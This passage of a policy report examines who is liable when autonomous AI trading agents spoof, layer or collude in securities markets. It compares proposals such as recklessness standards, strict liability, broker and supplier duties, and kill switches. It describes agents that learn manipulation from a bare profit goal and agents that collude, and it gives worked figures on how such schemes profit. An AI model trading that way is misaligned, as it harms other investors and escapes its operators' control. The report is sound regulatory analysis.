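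### What lawyers said in 2026

Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, writes in the firm's article series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always been "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". He sees agentic AI as a particularly direct threat to that approach. In another article in the series, he argues that liability and enforcement depend on attributing conduct to people and assessing their intent and control. An agent that plans and acts for long periods without direction makes both harder.

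Lawyers at Ropes & Gray also discuss how hard it is to prove intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. They advise financial firms to document what users intend and to audit the trading regularly. After the Athena case in 2014, Mayer Brown similarly told high-frequency firms to record legitimate reasons for their trading patterns.

Such records could help an honest operator, but a manipulator can also write down an instruction to "maximise profit within the law". Audits are more informative because they show what the operator learned and did next. If an audit finds manipulation and the firm changes nothing, prosecutors could use the audit as strong evidence of intent.

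### What a prosecutor could prove

In the instructed case, a prosecutor with genuine logs could present the operator's words, show that the same person controlled the accounts, and use the trading records to show that the agents followed the instruction. Reruns could also show that the agents usually traded differently without the instruction. This evidence could be stronger than Park's testimony, because a log doesn't depend on a witness's memory.

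Without the logs, the operator could claim that the agents had found the strategy themselves. *Coscia* allows a jury to infer intent from circumstantial evidence, but the jury in that case also knew the cancellation rules and had heard from the programmer. The prosecutor would have to rely on evidence such as accounts in false names, misleading answers to brokers, or a contract that explained the losing trades. Proof that the operator had deleted the logs after a warning would also help.

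In the profit-goal case, much depends on when the operator learned what the agents were doing. Suppose the agents start on 1 March, a broker describes the whole pattern to the operator on 1 June, and the operator keeps them running until 1 September. A prosecutor might prove intent for the period after 1 June. Before then, the operator's ignorance would probably defeat a criminal charge unless tests or other records showed earlier knowledge. The SEC could still bring a civil case for that earlier period if it could prove recklessness.

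In the separate-owners case, investigators might prove that a shared model caused the 100 accounts to trade together. That would tend to clear the owners, because it explains the pattern without a secret agreement. The most promising place to look for intent would then be the developer's internal messages. If employees had designed the product to move prices through its customers' trades, or had noticed the effect and deliberately strengthened it, their messages could be evidence of intent, as Athena's emails were. Without such evidence, a prosecutor could explain how the pattern arose but would have nobody to charge.

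## Proposed changes to who is liable and what must be proved

Scholars, lawmakers and regulators have proposed ways to close the gaps in liability that AI agents expose. Some would reduce what an authority has to prove about the operator, some would give brokers and suppliers more duties, and some would change how markets work so that manipulation is less profitable. Others argue that the existing rules are enough.

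### The case for leaving the law as it is

An operator who delegates trades to software can still be liable under US securities law. Most courts treat recklessness as enough in civil cases, and an operator who ignores a clear warning about the whole pattern will probably meet that standard. Brokers also have duties that don't depend on anyone's intent. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to prevent unlawful orders, among other risks, and can't leave those controls to the customer.

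The SEC first enforced this rule against the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to prove intent.

European rules work similarly. The AFM points out that algorithms at EU investment firms must not behave in unintended ways, and that firms must test them, monitor them and be able to reconstruct their decisions. A firm whose agent learns to spoof has therefore probably broken these rules, even if nobody can prove manipulation. The AFM adds in its factsheet that however complex a model becomes, a market participant using it "remains responsible for its trading behaviour".

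General rules also have the advantage of not requiring a definition of AI. In an earlier speech, *Engaging with the machine*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said she did not think the Bank yet needed to change its technology-neutral approach to supervising firms.

This argument is convincing for the instructed case, where the law is mostly clear but evidence is hard to find. Better logs would help more there than a new offence. The argument is also fairly strong for professional firms, which already have duties to test and supervise. It is weaker for a private individual who runs agents at home, because most of those duties don't apply and the SEC may struggle to prove recklessness before the first warning. In the separate-owners case, making each owner responsible for their own agent's 100 shares leaves nobody responsible for the combined effect.

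Joe Hall of Davis Polk thinks the strain on securities law is serious enough that Congress needs to act promptly. He contrasts this with the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto".

### Treating risky deployment as recklessness

A modest reform would still require recklessness but make it easier to prove against someone who releases a dangerous agent without precautions. Yavar Bathaee (2018) proposed a version of this in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. He would largely keep the usual tests of intent when AI only helps a person decide, but when AI acts autonomously, he would base liability on how transparent it is, what limits people placed on it and how carefully they monitored it.

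Suppose two operators use the same learning agent. One tests it in a simulator where other traders react, limits its share of trading and reviews its orders every week. The other connects it to 100 accounts without testing it. Now, the SEC would have to show that the danger was so obvious that the second operator must have known of it. Under the reform, the SEC would only have to show that such agents were known to manipulate and that the operator took no reasonable precautions.

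The effect of a recklessness standard depends on what counts as a known risk. If the experiments on simulated markets count as knowledge of the risk for every operator, releasing almost any learning agent could be reckless, and the standard would become close to strict liability. But if only an operator's own test results count, operators have a reason not to test.

Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying the tests they expect. An operator who skipped them would risk liability, while one who ran them and acted on the results would have good evidence of care. The AFM has suggested minimum records that would support such a system: model versions, retraining history, changes to the agent's objective and any human interventions. It also warns that later training can weaken earlier safeguards, so one test before release would not be enough.

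This reform would help most in the profit-goal case. It would not settle the dispute over whether real trades can be recklessly manipulative, a question Yeres and colleagues raised about futures law.

### An offence based on effect

Another option is to remove the need to prove state of mind in civil cases, as the EU and UK largely do. This would let a regulator act against misleading orders in the profit-goal case without proving what the operator expected. Azzutti would go further than the present EU rules, with a definition of manipulation centred on harm and separate layers of criminal and administrative liability.

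Harm is hard to define. Suppose the 100 accounts push a price up by four cents, and other investors trade 100,000 shares with one another before it falls back. The buyers overpay by $4,000, and the sellers gain the same amount. These investors lose nothing as a group, so a rule based on harm has to count the buyers' losses without subtracting the sellers' gains, or treat the inaccurate price as a harm in itself.

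A small effect is also hard to measure. The SEC did not have to prove an effect in Avalon's case, so a US offence that required proof of a price change could make small schemes harder to punish than they are now. EU law avoids much of this difficulty by also covering orders that are *likely* to give a misleading signal.

The main worry is that an effect-based offence would catch honest traders, such as the pension fund that needs 800 shares before the close. The fund could defend itself by showing a legitimate reason for the purchase if a person made the decision, but an operator may not know why an AI agent bought the shares. The defence would therefore favour firms whose agents keep good records, and it could discourage lawful strategies that are hard to explain.

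### Strict and employer-style liability

Under strict liability, operators would be liable for what their agents did even if the operators had been careful. In 2023, US senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a milder version in the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. It would have made people who deploy AI models liable for the models' conduct unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In practice, operators would have had to prove they were careful, whereas now the SEC has to prove they were reckless. Congress did not pass the bill.

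The case for strict liability rests on deterrence. As Idowu and colleagues explain, a sanction should make collusion pay less than compliance. The same reasoning applies to manipulation, which stops being worthwhile when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > profit

The scheme in the running example makes about $30,000 a year in one stock. If one such scheme in ten led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $300,000 to deter it. If authorities could penalise one in five because they no longer had to prove intent, a penalty above $150,000 would be enough. But strict liability would not raise the chance of finding the scheme.

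Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes extending employers' liability to algorithms. A company is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Diamantis would treat an algorithm as an employee if the company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. Futures law already holds principals responsible for what people acting for them do within the scope of their work, so extending this to software would not be radical.

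Employer's liability is hard to apply to manipulation, however. When a human trader manipulates a market, the employer is liable for an act that was wrongful because of the trader's intent. An algorithm has no intent in law, so a court would have to decide what makes its real purchases wrongful. The court could use a formal test of the agent's purpose, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, or combine employer's liability with an offence based on effect.

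Strict liability is least fair in the separate-owners case, where a hundred customers might all face penalties for what the model did, even though they could neither inspect it nor see one another's trades. Idowu and colleagues warn more generally that harsh sanctions could make AI agents too cautious to cooperate in legitimate ways. Lawmakers could protect ordinary customers by limiting strict liability to people who control several accounts. That would leave the separate-owners case unsolved, and investigators would still have to prove who controlled the accounts in the other two cases.

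### Duties on brokers

Brokers are an obvious place to add safeguards because they know their customers and can stop an order before it reaches the market. The existing rules could be strengthened to require brokers to check an agent before connecting it, review all agents' trading together and cut off any that appear to be manipulating the market.

If a retail broker sends orders through a wholesale dealer, the market access rule may apply only to the wholesaler, which doesn't know the customer. The retail broker still has general duties to supervise its business, but they were not written for outside agents. Congress or the SEC could make clear that a disclaimer like Robinhood's doesn't release a broker from its duties.

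Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, wants the SEC and the Department of Justice to seek harsher penalties against brokers, asset managers and similar firms for misconduct involving AI, but to be more lenient with firms that had tried to prevent it. His proposal, described in The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, is modelled on the "culpability score" in the federal sentencing guidelines. Aggravating facts raise a company's score and a good compliance programme lowers it. Lin prefers this case-by-case approach to legislation, which takes longer and may be overtaken by technology.

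Critics of regulation by enforcement say it leaves firms uncertain and can lead to different penalties for the same violation. Lin replies that regulators should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties and incentives. That would answer much of the criticism, but brokers still wouldn't know how the guidance applied to a new kind of agent until after an enforcement case. Legislation, which Hall prefers, would handle this problem better.

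A broker can also act only on the trading it sees, which in the running example comes from a tenth of the accounts. It would be unreasonable to penalise a broker for missing the scheme unless the part it saw looked suspicious or FINRA had warned it. It would be fairer to require brokers to respond quickly to such warnings, which Lek failed to do.

Cutting off an agent has risks too. If a broker blocks every order at once, the customer may be left with shares they can't sell. If several brokers shut down a popular agent together, they may cause a sudden drop in trading. EU investment firms must already be able to cancel all of an algorithm's unfilled orders immediately. Retail brokers could do the same for an agent's orders and still let customers close their positions by hand.

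### Duties on agent suppliers

In the separate-owners case, the supplier may be the only company that can see what the agents are doing across all 100 accounts. It could test many copies of its product together in a simulated market before release, watch for unexpected coordination afterwards, and pause or change the product if necessary. Testing a single copy would not reveal the problem, because an order for 20 shares does little by itself.

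The AFM notes that firms may be unable to reconstruct an agent's decisions if outside suppliers don't provide enough logging, version control or access to data. It says firms need contracts that preserve this information. Retail customers can't negotiate such contracts the way large investment firms can, so a direct legal duty on suppliers would matter more for the accounts in the running example.

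Testing could also improve the agents. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which learning programs set prices on competing platforms. The researchers penalised a program during learning whenever its platform's price exceeded the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. Trading agents would need a different penalty, since buying at a high price isn't itself a sign of collusion. The supplier might penalise an agent for profiting from price moves that its own orders caused, but that could also discourage ordinary large trades.

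Idowu and colleagues propose a range of restrictions on agents that misbehave. A platform could remove some of an agent's tools or communication channels, limit whom it can trade with, suspend it or ban it permanently. A developer could escape a ban by releasing a slightly modified model, so regulators could also apply the ban to the supplier or operator.

It would be more reasonable to place the supplier's duties on whoever sells or configures a model as a trading agent than on every developer of a general-purpose model. A developer may not know that a customer is using its model to trade, and it can't switch off a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Under this rule, someone who builds an agent from downloaded weights would take on the supplier's duties as well as the operator's.

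### Leniency and rewards for reporting

Competition authorities often offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In the EU's truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would avoid sanctions and keep or improve its payoff, while agents that reported later would receive less. This would give each agent a reason to report first. Platforms could also run whistleblower agents whose only goal is to find and report collusion.

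This might work for separately owned agents that exchange messages, like the sellers in the metal auction, although they may not have made any agreement they could confess to. It is much less promising for 100 agents with one operator, because the operator sets their rewards and would not reward them for reporting the scheme. An agent also has no legal liability of its own, so a regulator would have to give the immunity to its owner.

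An agent rewarded for making reports may learn to make false ones. Regulators could pay only when other evidence, such as trading records, confirms a report. That would protect innocent traders from penalties but not from investigations, and the agents could still flood regulators with reports.

People may be better informants, since a nominee, an employee of the operator or an engineer at the supplier could reveal what the orders don't show. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A scheme that earns $30,000 a year might never reach that threshold. Lowering the threshold for schemes that use many accounts would encourage more tips, though the SEC would have to review more weak ones.

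### Fees and limits on cancelled orders

Some measures would make manipulation less profitable without requiring anyone to prove fault. EU law already lets exchanges charge more for cancelled orders than for completed trades. It also requires them to be able to limit the number of unfilled orders for each trade, which they calculate as

orders / trades − 1

In the earlier layering example, 85 accounts cancel decoy orders and 15 sell shares. That makes 100 orders and 15 trades, or about 5.7 unfilled orders per trade. A lawful high-frequency trader that cancels 98% of its orders has a ratio of 49. Any limit on this ratio strict enough to stop the scheme would also stop the lawful trader.

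A fee on cancelled orders has a similar drawback. If the scheme sells 300 shares for one cent more than it otherwise could, it gains $3. A fee of four cents per cancelled order would make it unprofitable, because its 85 cancellations would cost $3.40. A spoofer who used a single large decoy would pay only four cents, so the fee falls most heavily on schemes split into small orders. But a market maker with 49 cancellations per trade would pay $1.96 per trade, and it earns only about $1 on a 100-share trade if the gap between bid and ask is two cents.

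Evidence from Canada suggests that other investors would bear some of the cost. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) studied a regulatory fee on order messages that began in April 2012. Messages fell by 30%, but the bid-ask spread widened by 9%.

Exchanges could exempt registered market makers from cancellation fees and limits, but this would favour established firms. They could instead give every account some free cancellations, which would protect ordinary investors but also cover decoy accounts that each cancel only one order. Neither fees nor limits would affect manipulation through real purchases.

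### Periodic auctions

In a periodic auction, the exchange collects orders for a set time and then fills as many as possible at a single price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed holding such auctions as often as every tenth of a second, mainly to end the race to trade a tiny fraction of a second before everyone else.

Orders in their design stay hidden until the auction, which would make spoofing harder because other traders can't react to a decoy they can't see. Some decoys might still work if the exchange published unfilled orders after each auction and carried them over to the next. Hidden orders may also hinder collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions let bidders signal to one another and punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Sealed bids make it easier to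 break the agreement without being caught immediately.

Auctions every tenth of a second would do little about a burst of real purchases, such as the 2,000 shares that the 100 accounts could buy in half a minute. Less frequent auctions would dilute the burst:

| Auction interval | Other trading | Scheme's purchases | Scheme's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a minute | 1,300 shares | 2,000 shares | 61% |
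| One hour | 154,000 shares | 2,000 shares | 1.3% |

The drawback is that investors might have to wait up to an hour to trade, and could not respond to news in the meantime. Supporters could reply that many long-term investors don't need to trade within seconds. Infrequent auctions also don't remove the incentive to manipulate, because many contracts may depend on the auction price. Athena, for example, made its profits around Nasdaq's closing auction.

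### Market-wide halts

The Bank of England is studying a more drastic safeguard. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to the headline of Popowicz (2026).

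Halts are useful when trading becomes faster than people can control. Temple Law School's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* reports that Lin makes a similar point about AI systems that are "too fast to stop". But a low-intensity scheme would almost never trigger a halt. US exchanges already limit sudden price moves in individual stocks, and for a large company's $20 stock the usual limit is 5%, or $1, compared with the four-cent push in the running example.

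Halts also stop honest investors from selling or reducing their risk, and traders may rush to sell if they expect one. A halt limited to one agent product would be less disruptive and more relevant to cases where the agents have separate owners. If a faulty update made thousands of agents buy together, brokers could pause that product while everyone else kept trading. Brokers would need a reliable way to identify the product's orders, such as the identifiers India uses.

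### What regulators had said by late 2026

The AFM combined its position on responsibility with closer supervision. On 1 April, it told investment firms and banks to build the European securities regulator's expectations on algorithmic trading into their risk management. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that firms' annual self-assessments would focus on AI, the definition of an algorithm, and controls over customers' direct access to markets. The AFM plans to supervise firms with transparent, well-governed models more predictably and to examine opaque models more closely. It has also opened a debate about whether authorities need new powers when interactions between models disrupt trading.

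Azzutti had proposed a more formal version of this in 2024. His risk-based rules for AI trading systems, modelled on the EU's AI Act, would impose stricter requirements on riskier applications throughout their development and use. They would abandon the principle that financial rules should treat all technologies alike.

The Bank of England has become less confident in that principle. In June, Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that more sophisticated accountability rules might be needed and asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, but she did not propose a new liability rule.

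As of November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority, and it identified unresolved questions about who is liable and who should compensate customers when automated transactions go wrong. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. It has also contributed to the international Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI use, which cover testing, management oversight and incidents.

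A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October helps explain the limited sense of urgency. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally and provide little information about individuals who trade at home.

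In January, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. In April, the two authorities agreed to take steps in response, Computer Weekly reported. Individual managers may already face consequences. In 2024, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned that heads of trading would be responsible if AI strategies went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*.

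In July, the US SEC and CFTC were developing frameworks for governing AI, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). As of mid-August, the SEC had not publicly answered the House Democrats' questions about liability.

### The proposals applied to the three variants

The table assumes that investigators have found the scheme and know who deployed the agents. Duties on brokers and suppliers would apply in addition to the operator's liability.

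| Proposal | Instructed case | Profit-goal case | Separate-owners case | What an authority must prove | Lawful trading it might deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present US law | Operator | Operator, if reckless | Probably nobody | Intent, or often recklessness | No additional trading |
| Treat risky deployment as recklessness | Operator | Operator who took no precautions | Perhaps the supplier | A known risk and a lack of reasonable care | Experiments with new agents |
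| Effect-based civil offence | Operator | Operator, if orders mislead | Doubtful | A false signal or artificial price | Large purchases near the close |
| Strict liability with a defence of reasonable steps | Operator | Operator who can't show care | Possibly every owner | Manipulative orders by the operator's agent | Small investors' use of agents |
| Employer-style liability | Operator, if a company | Operator, if a company | Perhaps the supplier | Control, benefit and a wrongful act by the agent | Automated trading by companies |
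| Broker duties | Broker with poor controls | Broker with poor controls | Broker with poor controls | Inadequate checks or response | Unusual but honest strategies |
| Supplier duties | Supplier that failed to act | Supplier that failed to test or act | Supplier that failed to test or act | Inadequate testing or monitoring | New agent products |
| Leniency and rewards | Operator, with an insider's help | Operator, with an insider's help | Supplier, if an insider reveals wrongdoing | The same as for the underlying offence | Honest trading that attracts false reports |
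| Fees or limits on cancelled orders | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Only that orders were cancelled | Market making |
| Periodic auctions | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Trading that can't wait |
| Market-wide halts | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Only that the trigger was met | Selling or hedging in a crisis |

In the profit-goal case, the recklessness reform looks like the best compromise, because it would penalise careless operators without making careful ones liable for every unexpected outcome. In the separate-owners case, a supplier's duty to test and monitor makes more sense than penalising 100 customers. An authority could also realistically prove a breach of that duty, since the supplier's records would show whether it had tested many copies together and how it responded when it noticed a problem.
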